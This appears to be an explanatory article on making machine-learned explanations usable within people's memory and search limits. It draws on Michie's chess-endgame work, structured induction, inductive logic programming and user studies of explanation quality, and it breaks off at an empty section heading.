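# Designing machine-learned explanations for people with limited search and working memory

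## Why can a correct machine-learned rule be useless to the person who reads it?

A machine-learned explanation is a description that a program derives from data to help people understand a task, check a decision or learn to do the task themselves. It may be an if-then rule, a decision tree or a few sentences from a language model. An accurate explanation can still be useless, because people can keep only a few things in mind while applying a rule. They can also consider only a small number of candidates when they look for a rule unaided. Research on these limits combines artificial intelligence, logic and cognitive psychology, and much of it goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence. He argued from the 1970s onwards that engineers should judge a program partly by whether people can follow it.

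Michie's test bed was the chess endgame, the last phase of a game, when only a few pieces remain. Endgames are small enough for a computer to solve completely but hard enough to trouble masters. In king and pawn against king, White wins by walking the pawn to the far side of the board, where it becomes a queen, and Black draws by stopping it. Shapiro (1983) counted 83,622 legal positions with Black to move in an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*. A computer can find the result of every one by working backwards from finished games.

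Shapiro gave these solved positions to ID3, a learning program by Ross Quinlan that produces decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. Here, each question tested one of 32 properties of a position, such as whether the black king can capture the pawn at once. Shapiro varied the program's settings to obtain 128 different trees, all of which classified every position correctly. But Shapiro rated trees of this kind "poor" for human use. ID3 had picked its training examples and ordered its questions on statistical grounds, with no plan that a chess player would recognise.

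### Too much to remember, too much to work out

An earlier, more public failure came in 1977, when Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a program for king and queen against king and rook to a conference in Toronto, as Michie and Johnston (1984) describe in *The Creative Computer*. The program was a table of about four million positions, each with its best move. With few exceptions, the side with the queen can force a win in this ending. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the queen's side against the table and could not win despite many attempts, although every position they faced was winning. The table's defence repeatedly separated king and rook, which players are taught never to do in this ending. The two masters wanted to know the strategy behind the moves, but there was none to report because each move was simply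 an entry in the table.

Michie's diagnosis starts from the fact that very different programs can play such an endgame perfectly. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, goes through the options and how much space and time each needs.

A complete lookup table is one extreme. It needs almost no calculation, since playing a move takes a single lookup, but it needs a great deal of memory. An early table for king and pawn against king had 98,304 entries, which is 24 squares for the pawn (mirror symmetry removes half of the board) times 64 squares for each of the two kings. The count rises to about four million for king and queen against king and rook. A person reading one entry a second would need 46 days without sleep to get through it. A table for the whole of chess would need an entry for each of some $10^{50}$ positions.

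A program at the other extreme contains only the rules of chess and the principle that one side's gain is the other side's loss. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that even for the full game it would take only about $10^4$ bytes of code. But it has to do a lot of calculation, because it must follow every move and every reply until the game is decided. According to Shapiro's thesis, a simple search may have to go nine half-moves deep and visit 30,000 positions to decide whether the pawn can reach the far side without help from its king, which is one small part of king and pawn against king. Michie and Johnston estimate that the brain makes about 18 elementary discriminations a second during intellectual work, give or take half. At one discrimination per position and with no slips, that search would take a person almost half an hour. A complete search would take far longer, because the longest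 wins in this endgame run to 19 moves.

Anybody could look up a move in the table, as they would a number in a telephone directory, but the entries give no hint of why a move is good. Anybody can understand the bare search program and even check that it is right, but nobody can carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few layers of move and countermove. In van Emden and Vellino's terms, the table is human-executable but not human-intelligible, and the search program is the reverse.

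A chess endgame program can combine memory and calculation instead of relying entirely on one. It can group positions into classes and store a move for each class. It can also split the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and search only as far as the next goal. Because a search tree grows exponentially with depth, several shallow searches take much less calculation than a single deep one. Michie used the term "human window" for the range in which a program needs no more memory or calculation than a person has. Van Emden and Vellino describe it as the overlap between what people can understand and what they can carry out.

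Michie thought this problem extended beyond chess. A favourite example was a steel mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens in the 1970s, where computers controlled the rollers and human operators stayed on as supervisors. The operators could not make sense of what the automatic controls were doing. At first they stepped in when the system was working as intended. Later, having learned to stand back, they failed to step in when it was going wrong. According to Shapiro, productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The system's mathematical models were good, but its reasoning was not available in a form that a supervisor could follow in time to act on it.

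### Structured induction

Shapiro's trees were already somewhere between a table and a search, so being in between is evidently not enough to make a rule useful to its reader. Shapiro and Tim Niblett developed a remedy they called structured induction, which borrows from ordinary programming the practice of breaking a large task into procedures.

A chess expert first names the considerations that decide the endgame. If a programmer can code one of them directly, it becomes an attribute, which is a question the tree can use. If not, the expert breaks it down further until the programmer can code every part. Learning then proceeds upwards from the lowest subproblems. For each one, ID3 learns a small tree from examples. The expert tries the tree on new positions, corrects it and approves it, and the approved tree gets a meaningful name. In the tree one level up, that name serves as a single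 question.

*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) argues for leaving the rules to a machine even when an expert is available, because experts hold much of their skill in an intuitive form that they cannot put into words. This share grows with the difficulty of the skill. Experts are much better at choosing instructive examples, which is how they already teach apprentices.

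For king and pawn against king, the top level of the result consists of six yes-or-no questions. With Black to move, Black loses if the pawn can promote without its king's help, or if White has or can reach a standard winning arrangement of king and pawn. Black also loses if the position meets the winning conditions for a pawn on the edge of the board, on the fifth or sixth rank, or on the seventh. The last question covers a small group of remaining positions where Black can stop either of two winning plans but not both. If every answer is no, the game is a draw. Five of the six questions each have their own small tree, the largest with 20 nodes.

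The structure helped the learning program as well as the reader. An unstructured tree for this endgame needed 304 training examples, while the structured one needed about 60. In a harder endgame, king and pawn against king and rook with the pawn one step from promotion, the structure reduced the number from 175 to 61. Shapiro then ran ID3 on those 61 examples without the structure. The resulting trees removed, on average, only 0.151 of the 0.959 bits of uncertainty about whether White wins from a random position. By that measure, the expert's breakdown of the problem supplied about 84 percent of the information, although Shapiro allows that ID3 may simply cope badly with many attributes at once.

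Shapiro also measured what the different programs for king and pawn against king cost to run:

| Program | Memory (kilobytes) | Average time per position (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| Structured tree | 6.8 | 19.1 |
| Unstructured trees, average of 128 | 7.0 | 23.9 |
| Unstructured trees, fastest | 6.9 | 13.9 |

The trees use about half the memory of the table and take several times as long to run, as the trade-off predicts. But the structured tree and the average unstructured one use nearly the same memory and time, and 36 of the 128 unstructured trees took less computation to run than the structured one. This is a problem for van Emden and Vellino's claim that economy alone pushes a programmer towards the kind of concepts that people use. Economy may well push programs towards the middle of the range, but Shapiro's figures suggest that a program there can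 be economical and correct and still make no sense to anyone. Memory and running time on a computer are at best a rough measure of the effort a rule demands of a person.

Shapiro built the structured trees and also judged how good they were for people, ranking them "good" when the training examples came from the solved database and "excellent" when they came from an expert. Shapiro turned the solution of the harder endgame into an English manual and predicted that it "could have value as a tutorial aid". In the simpler endgame, Shapiro and Niblett had kept adjusting individual attributes to repair single errors, until the attributes became, in Shapiro's words, "cumbersome and internally opaque". The trees stayed short while their questions became harder to understand, so a short tree can still be hard to follow.

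Sometimes a rule can be made easier to understand by accepting a few mistakes. Dropping two special-case attributes from the tree for whether the pawn can run shrank it from 17 nodes to 13, and it still classified 99.998 percent of the relevant positions correctly. Shapiro suggested that for harder problems it might be better to keep a rule inside the human window and deal with the exceptions separately. Gaines (1995), in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, later built exceptions into the notation itself. An EDAG, or exception directed acyclic graph, can express both trees and rules, often more compactly. When Gaines used EDAGs to rebuild Shapiro's harder endgame, the version a program learned was very similar to the one made with experts, and Gaines judged both small and comprehensible.

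### Michie's three criteria

Everyone discussed here had opinions about which programs people could understand, but hardly anyone had a way to test this. Michie proposed a test in 1988 as part of three criteria for machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues restate the criteria in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* as follows.

A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, as rules or formulas that a person could in principle read. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

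Shapiro's unstructured trees meet the strong criterion because they are symbolic, and anyone can print one out and read each question in it. They still fail the ultra-strong criterion if reading them leaves chess players no better at judging positions. Michie asked whether people given an explanation do better than people who studied the same examples on their own. This is a harder test than comparing them with people given nothing, and it can show that an explanation is useless or even harmful.

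Muggleton and colleagues say that most modern machine learning falls under the weak criterion. They say nobody before them had documented an attempt to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion, which they attribute to the lack of a working measure of human comprehension.

Michie had ambitious uses in mind for a system that could pass. In a report from the same year, Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a search for "ultra-complex" domains, in which experts lack adequate concepts and could not develop them unaided, so only a machine could teach them. They first tried king and two bishops against king and knight, but John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it and at least partly mastered it. They then moved on to king and two bishops against king and queen, sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines, and asked them to divide it into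 phases. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments stay private.

### The grandparent rule

Chess endgames are poor examples for teaching the underlying logic, because the reader has to know chess. Later work in Michie's tradition often used family relations instead, and one relation is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of things. *father(X,Y)* is a predicate with two places, and it is true when X is the father of Y. Suppose a learner knows who is whose father and who is whose mother. These predicates are its background knowledge, the concepts it has before learning starts. The task is to define *grandparent* from examples. Here is a correct answer:

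```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

Each line is a clause, or if-then rule. The sign in the middle means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and", so the second line means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. A set of clauses is a logic program, and inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that produces such programs. An ILP system takes positive examples (John is a grandparent of Harry) and negative ones (Harry is not a grandparent of John) and searches for a set of clauses that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

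The same relation has a shorter definition:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The predicate *parent* was not in the background knowledge, so a learner that introduces it has carried out predicate invention. Shapiro's experts did something similar when they named a subproblem, but here the program does it unaided. Unlike the experts' subproblems, an invented predicate comes without an English name, which matters to the reader. In the version that Muggleton and colleagues print, *parent* appears as *p1* and *grandparent* as *p*.

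A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all rules it could consider as the answer, and it grows quickly with the number of known relations. Suppose the only clauses allowed are those of the pattern above, in which X stands in one known relation to Z and Z in another to Y. With *father* and *mother* as the known relations, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible clauses and 15 different non-empty programs. With ten known relations, there are 100 possible clauses and 3,921,225 programs with exactly four clauses. A computer can deal with a space of that size, but a person who tries to guess the rule from the examples will consider a tiny fraction of it, and will do well only if the right answer is among the first things that come to mind.

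People's limited capacity for search restricts their ability to find a rule, because finding one means searching the hypothesis space. Someone who is given a rule doesn't need to do that search, but still has to carry out the rule's steps, which limited working memory can make difficult.

### Seven, four and the number of clauses

People need working memory, the small store that holds and manipulates information during a task, to carry out steps in their heads. Suppose John is Mary's father, Mary is Harry's mother, and the question is whether John is Harry's grandparent. A reader of the three-clause program has to remember the question, find someone whose parent is John, and then check whether that person, Mary, is a parent of Harry. The check takes two attempts, because the clause with *father* fails before the clause with *mother* succeeds, and the reader has to remember Mary's name throughout.

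George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reported that people who hear a list of digits, letters or words can repeat back about seven of them. Miller used the word "chunk" for a group of items that a person stores and recalls as one. What counts as a chunk depends on the person. One of Miller's colleagues learned to recode runs of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and concluded that people hold about four chunks in working memory when they cannot rehearse the items or group them into larger units.

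Computer scientists adopted the figure of seven. Michie and Johnston list it among the working parameters of the brain. Shapiro concluded that people can handle a decision tree if it is linear, so that each test either gives the answer or leads to the next test, and has no more than about seven tests. Michie built that restriction into CDL-1, a programming language that accepts only expressions of this kind. Early work in ILP followed the rule of thumb of keeping a definition to seven plus or minus two clauses.

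Limiting the number of clauses is sensible, since shorter definitions are easier to use, other things being equal, but the psychological justification is shaky. Miller and Cowan counted items that people store and recall, and a clause is not an item in that sense, because it may contain one condition or six. A reader also does not have to hold all the clauses in memory at once. Someone working through Shapiro's six questions about the pawn can take them one at a time and forget each as soon as the answer is no. If the questions are on paper, the reader does not have to remember the list either.

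A short program can also be demanding to work through. *Ancestor* needs only two clauses: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. The second clause is recursive, so a reader checking whether Anna is an ancestor of Tom may have to apply it again at each generation. If everybody in the family has several children, the reader must also remember which branches are still untried. How much they must remember depends on the family and barely at all on the number of clauses.

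A limit on working memory is hard to convert into a limit on program length, partly because what counts as a chunk depends on the reader. English speakers already know the word *parent*, so the three-clause program that defines it is in effect a single clause for them. A reader who sees *p1* instead and does not recognise it has to learn all three clauses. Whether the limit is seven chunks or Cowan's four, it would have to apply to what a particular reader holds in memory at the busiest moment of a particular calculation, and the length of the program is not enough to determine that. A more recent proposal, the cognitive window, replaces the clause count with an estimate of the work needed to apply a rule, and adds a condition on the size of the hypothesis space.

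### Explaining a rule and explaining a decision

So far "explanation" has meant the whole rule, but people often want to know only why the system decided a particular case as it did. For example, John is Harry's grandparent because John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. Because this explanation uses only one path through the program, a reader can check it without knowing the full definition, but may not learn that a person can also be a grandparent through two fathers in a row, or two mothers.

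Expert systems of the 1980s, programs that gave specialist advice, had to offer both kinds of explanation. Shapiro explained single decisions through self-commenting, a technique based on a proposal by Michie. Each subproblem and attribute carries a question in English, and the program prints the question and then the answer as it works through a position. When a complete database for the harder endgame became available, it showed that the structured rule misjudged 15 of the 209,718 positions. Shapiro used the commentary to find the faulty attributes and corrected all 15 errors in under two hours, whereas errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long. However, Shapiro was an expert reader who had built the rule, and the new database presumably helped too.

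A program outside the human window is likely to be as hard to explain one decision at a time as it is to explain as a whole. Michie and Johnston point out that a search program can output its entire analysis when someone asks why it chose a move, but that this may run to a million or even a hundred million positions. Thompson's table has the opposite problem, since all one can say about any of its moves is that it is in the table.

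The two kinds of explanation are also judged by different tests. Michie's ultra-strong criterion is based on how people perform after the machine has taught them, which in practice means giving them new cases and no further help. An explanation of one decision can improve that performance only if readers generalise from it correctly. It is better suited to exposing a wrong reason for a correct decision. Shapiro found two positions in which White was already checkmated. The program had an attribute for checkmate, but it correctly classified both positions as not won for White because of other attributes that had nothing to do with mate. The chess experts were not disturbed at first, since checkmate is so rare in this endgame that they do not look for it. Shapiro was more concerned, because anyone who asked for the commentary on either position would have received the right answer with the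 wrong reason.

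## How can comprehension be measured?

To apply Michie's ultra-strong criterion, an experimenter has to score how well somebody has understood a rule. Muggleton and colleagues borrowed a method from school reading tests. In their example, a child reads that people long believed chimpanzees to be the cleverest animals after man, but that dolphins may be cleverer still, and is then asked which animals people think may be the cleverest. Some answers are in the passage and the child has to infer others. The score is the share of correct answers. For a logic program, the reader studies the clauses and a few facts about who is whose parent, then answers questions such as whether the relation *p* holds between John and Harry.

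### Scoring a rule for a group of readers

One definition of comprehensibility is the mean accuracy with which people from a given population use a program to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The experimenter draws the new cases at random from everything the program applies to. The definition specifies a population because a program that logic students follow easily may confuse other people.

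They also define four other quantities. Inspection time is the average time people study the program before applying it. Predicate recognition is how often people give the correct everyday name, such as *parent*, to a predicate shown under a meaningless label such as *p1*. Naming time is how long they study the program before offering a name. Textual complexity is the number of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the program, counting every occurrence, so measuring it requires no participants. Each clause of the four-clause *grandparent* program has three predicates and six variables, so the program's textual complexity is 36. The version with the invented predicate *parent* has a textual complexity of 21.

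Textual complexity and inspection time are easier to obtain than a test score, but neither is a safe substitute for one. The definition of *great-grandparent* has a textual complexity of 96 when written with only *father* and *mother*, while *ancestor* has only 30. With *parent* as an invented predicate, the figures are 24 and 27. The first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues mainly tested whether invented predicates help, and participants saw each relation in one of these two versions. They scored lowest on *ancestor*, which has a recursive clause, but textual complexity only counts symbols and gives recursion no extra weight.

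People who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation of −0.38 leaves about 86 percent of the variation in scores unexplained. The recorded time also ran from when a problem appeared until people had answered its seven questions, so it included answering as well as studying.

### The explanatory effect

Michie's criterion is comparative, so one comprehension score is not enough. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore subtract one score from another:

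$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

The explanatory effect is $C_{ex} - C$, where $C_{ex}$ is people's mean accuracy on new cases after briefly studying an explanation based on the machine's rule, and $C$ is the mean accuracy of people who studied only the examples (the self-learning condition). An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. Otherwise it has no observable effect.

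Suppose that a test has 15 questions and that self-learners average 9 correct answers. With invented scores, the three cases look like this:

| Case | After the explanation | After self-learning | Explanatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 9 of 15 (0.60) | +0.20 |
| Null | 9 of 15 (0.60) | 9 of 15 (0.60) | 0 |
| Harmful | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 9 of 15 (0.60) | −0.20 |

Suppose both groups had averaged 0.30 before training. In the harmful case, the people who saw the explanation still improved to 0.40, but they would have improved more by working through the examples on their own. An experimenter who tested only the explained group, before and after training, would have reported that the explanation helped.

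### What people can be asked to do

Researchers who study explanations of other kinds of models have a wider range of tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluation at the time relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the alternatives into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses the real users and the real task, or a part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses.
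- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people at all. A formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional measures were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated. The old rule of seven plus or minus two clauses was a functional measure used without that validation.

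They described several tasks at the human-grounded level, and the differences are easiest to see with the *grandparent* rule. In forward simulation, a person gets the rule and a family tree and predicts what the program will output for John and Harry, even if that output is wrong. For example, if the program had learned only the clauses that start with *father*, the correct prediction for a grandmother would be "no". But if the rule is correct, anyone who already knows what a grandparent is can score full marks without reading the clauses.

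In a verification task, the reader also sees the program's supposed output and decides whether it follows from the rule. This is less work than producing the output, because the reader has to check only one answer. The reader may pass by following a single path through the program, and guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time.

Counterfactual simulation gives readers an input and its output and asks what change to the input would produce a different output. A good answer requires some idea of what the decision depends on, but a reader may find one change that works and know nothing about the others. Experimenters also tend to restrict the allowed changes for simplicity. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for instance, participants could alter only one attribute.

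Experimenters can also ask people to rate their own understanding or to choose the better of two explanations. These questions are easy to ask, and the next two parts of this section discuss how far to trust the answers.

Comprehension is harder to fake in a written description. Ai and colleagues had people play a game equivalent to noughts and crosses and then describe the strategy behind some of their moves. They graded each description from 0 to 4 against the machine's rule. A description scored 1 if it correctly described at least one concept in the rule, such as "This move gives me a pair", and 2 if it covered them all. To score 3, it also had to state the concepts unambiguously and in the order in which the rule applies them. To score 4, it had to explain why the move works, for instance that the opponent can block only one of two threats.

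This kind of grading can underrate players, who can evidently play better than they can explain. No player gave an answer above level 2 for positions that take three moves to win. Yet the groups had chosen correctly on between 48 and 74 percent of the moves they were describing, even though the researchers had preferred to ask about moves that players got wrong or hesitated over. A player who had found a sound strategy different from the machine's would also get a low grade.

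### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Forward simulation is a proxy task. People outside a laboratory rarely need to guess what a program will output, since they can usually look. They need to make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from the proxy task also hold when people make decisions.

Their participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong on six. It gave one of two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI considered similar. Ingredient-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had identified, sometimes incorrectly. For example, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Everyone who saw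 explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions and were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. They trusted the example-based AI slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62 percent said they would rather use it.

In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. The 18 who had no AI scored 46 percent, the 19 who saw the AI's recommendations without explanations scored 68 percent, and the 65 who also saw explanations scored 74 percent. This time the preferences were reversed, with 63 percent preferring the ingredient-based AI and 65 percent trusting it more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48 percent of the time with ingredient-based explanations, compared with 63 percent with example-based ones. When the AI was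 right, the two kinds of explanation did about equally well.

So a designer who relied on the proxy task would have found no difference in performance, and one who asked users of the real system what they preferred would have picked the explanation that left them more exposed to errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect the proxy and real tasks gave different results because they require different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but when making their own decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation.

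In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. This is a problem for experimenters, because thinking aloud is a standard way to study how people use a system.

The explanations in this study also helped only modestly. The AI was right on 75 percent of the plates, so a person who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 percent, one percentage point more than the people with explanations did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

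### Ratings and scores in recent trials

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 participants to choose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension. Everyone saw the best answer after each of ten practice scenarios. A third of the participants got no explanation with it. Another third got an "actionable" explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The rest got an uninformative "placebic" explanation, which might say only that filing at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. Participants were then tested on ten new scenarios without any explanations.

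On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Other ratings were better indicators of performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error. However, they gave this rating after the test, which had shown them their error on every answer, so they may simply have been reporting their results.

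Ratings can also fail to match performance when the explanation is inaccurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight covered exactly that stretch for one group and overlapped it by 85, 70 or 55 percent for the others. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

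Mean accuracy fell from 69 percent with the accurate highlight to 52.5 percent with the least accurate one, where guessing would give 50 percent. But 37 percent of the people shown the least accurate highlight still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those shown the accurate one. People's ratings of the explanation correlated with their accuracy when the highlight was fully correct (between 0.28 and 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise.

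Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used. With the accurate highlight, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Of these 23, only 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, and two reported none. By contrast, 12 of the 14 people who described the pattern correctly also predicted well. Some of the good predictors may have known the pattern but been unable to describe it, while others may have learned how to use the highlight without working out the rule. One open question at the end of a session can't distinguish between these cases.

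A low score is also ambiguous. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding a visual explanation into perceiving its parts, making sense of what they show, and connecting this to the model. Its 455 participants worked with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. They were right 51 percent of the time and on average 73 percent confident, but the score doesn't show which of the three steps failed. In written answers collected by Baer and colleagues, 23 of 200 participants described only the highlight, not the curve underneath, so they may have struggled with the format before they got to the rule.

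### Choices that change the answer

The definition of comprehensibility excludes "further sight" of the program, but in Muggleton and colleagues' first experiment, after people had studied a program, the next page showed it again beside the first question. Keeping the program in view tests whether people can carry out its steps, while removing it also tests whether they remember it, which presumably lowers scores more for long rules than for short ones. Both tests are useful, since a supervisor may have a manual on the desk while an apprentice who has finished training works from memory. Michie's criterion, though, calls for removing the explanation, as Shymanski and colleagues did and as Ai and colleagues did in their game.

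The choice of control group matters just as much. Shymanski's actionable explanations led to clearly lower average error than placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but the difference from no explanation, 2.52 against 2.87 years, just missed significance (p = 0.07). When participants were scored by the bonus payments they earned, the group with actionable explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.04). The bonus shrank by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it did not distinguish between errors of four years and larger ones. Whether these explanations pass Michie's test at the usual threshold therefore depends on which of these two reasonable scores one uses. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, similarly notes that heatmaps may look more or less useful depending on whether they are compared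 with AI support without explanation or with another type of explanation.

In the experiment by Ai and colleagues, the self-learning group and the group given the machine's explanations both learned the idea of a "pair", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The machine's strategy relies on that idea. Both groups also saw which of two moves was correct in each of nine training positions. The trial therefore measured what the explanations added to the concept and the examples. A self-learning group that had never heard of pairs might well have done worse, which would have made the explanations look better.

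Experiments also need to control for time and practice. In their second experiment, which used an invented chemistry problem, Muggleton and colleagues tested one group before and after it saw the machine's rule. Some of any improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice, so a second group first did an unrelated task of similar length, then saw the rule and took the test only once.

If people already know the answer, no explanation can improve their score. Ai and colleagues ran into this ceiling effect when they first used noughts and crosses. Three trials, with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, showed no consistent effect. The researchers concluded that the adults had played the game too much before, and thought the children were overwhelmed by the amount of information. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by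 capturing all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares and the winning combinations are the same, but players no longer see the familiar lines.

Even then, Ai and colleagues analysed only the 58 of 90 online participants whose scores before training were within one standard deviation of the mean. Selecting people by a score from before the training doesn't in itself favour either group, since the rule applies to both. But the result then holds only for middling players, and we can infer little from it about beginners who are lost or players who are already good. Researchers could also choose the cut-off after seeing the data, unless they have committed to one beforehand.

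Excluding people for what they do during the test is riskier. Muggleton and colleagues dropped six of the 84 people who finished their first experiment because they answered "don't know" to more than half the questions. Some of the six may not have been trying, but others may have found the programs incomprehensible, and leaving those people out would raise the measured comprehensibility.

### What a sound trial needs

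Before recruiting participants, it is worth checking how much an explanation could improve their decisions. Guo and colleagues first calculate the difference between the best expected score for someone who makes ideal use of all the information about each case and the best expected score for someone who knows only how common each outcome is. In a medical example, they give 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a needless biopsy and 0.5 for not doing one. On a set of hospital records and chest X-rays, the difference was about 0.12 points, or a quarter of the lower score. They then subtract the part of this gain that people already achieve unaided. If little remains, even a perfect explanation will have no measurable effect.

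They also prove that an ideal reasoner who has all this information gains nothing from an explanation computed from the same information and the model's output. Such explanations can help only because people fail to extract everything from the information they have. A trial therefore has to use people with the same limits as the intended readers, under similar time pressure. Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes, but a language model's memory limits may be very different from a person's.

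The trial then needs random assignment, a self-learning group that gets the same examples and the same time, and test questions that people have not seen. Ai and colleagues fell slightly short of the last requirement, because their final test used rotated and flipped versions of the positions in the first test. Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to include explanations written by people is also sensible if the machine is meant to replace a teacher or a manual, because its explanations may be better than nothing but worse than those of somebody who knows the subject.

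Small groups are a common weakness. In a second sample, Ai and colleagues compared two self-learning students with seven who had seen explanations, after several others had left partway through. A comparison this small can't provide strong evidence, and if people leave one group more often than the other, the groups are no longer random. Counting answers instead of people can hide how small a group is. Buçinca and colleagues compared 74 with 68 percent using a test with 2,014 degrees of freedom, which suggests that they treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations.

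Finally, a study can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. Baer and colleagues therefore registered their hypotheses, sample size and exclusion rules in advance, along with the smallest loss of accuracy they would care about, which was 10 percentage points, or two questions in 20. This let them distinguish evidence against a loss that large from an inconclusive result. Reducing the highlight's overlap from 70 to 55 percent lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and they could rule out a loss of 10 or more. Reducing it from 100 to 85 percent lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so they called that comparison inconclusive. Scores varied more than they had planned for because, with an accurate explanation, some people understood the task and others stayed near chance. This made the estimated average imprecise even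 with about 50 people in each group.

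## How far can people search for a rule on their own?

A machine's explanation can help more than self-learning only if people who study the examples alone are less likely to find the rule than people who are given the explanation. The explanatory effect therefore depends partly on how well people search on their own. Psychologists have studied this kind of search since the 1950s, mostly with artificial categories, where they can count the possible rules.

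### Choosing what to test

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used 81 cards that differed in the number of figures, their shape, their colour and the number of borders, with three possible values for each. The experimenter chose a rule, such as "red circles", and pointed out one card that fitted it. The participant then tried to work out the rule by choosing more cards, one at a time, and being told whether each fitted.

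If the rule is a conjunction, meaning a card must have every property the rule names, there are 255 candidates. Each attribute can take one of three values or not matter, and at least one has to matter. The first card that fits cuts them down to 15.

Bruner and colleagues described four strategies. In one, simultaneous scanning, a person keeps track of all the remaining candidate rules and picks cards that eliminate as many as possible, which saves tests but puts a heavy load on memory. In another, successive scanning, a person tests one candidate at a time, which is easier but wastes tests.

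Conservative focusing starts from a card that fits the rule and changes one attribute at a time. Suppose the card shows three red circles with two borders. If a card with three green circles and two borders also fits, colour is irrelevant, and if it doesn't, red is part of the rule. Four such tests identify the rule. The person has to remember only the first card and which attributes matter, and never has to list the 15 candidates. Focus gambling changes several attributes at once. This saves tests if the new card fits, but if it doesn't, the person can't tell which change was responsible.

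Focusing takes so little effort because the rule is a conjunction. If the rule is "red or circle" instead, a focuser who starts from a red circle will fail. Green circles fit because they are circles, so the focuser crosses off colour. Red squares fit because they are red, so the focuser also crosses off shape and is left with no rule. A person who doesn't know the rule's form therefore can't rely on focusing. The *grandparent* program, for example, is an "or" of four clauses.

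### Six types of category

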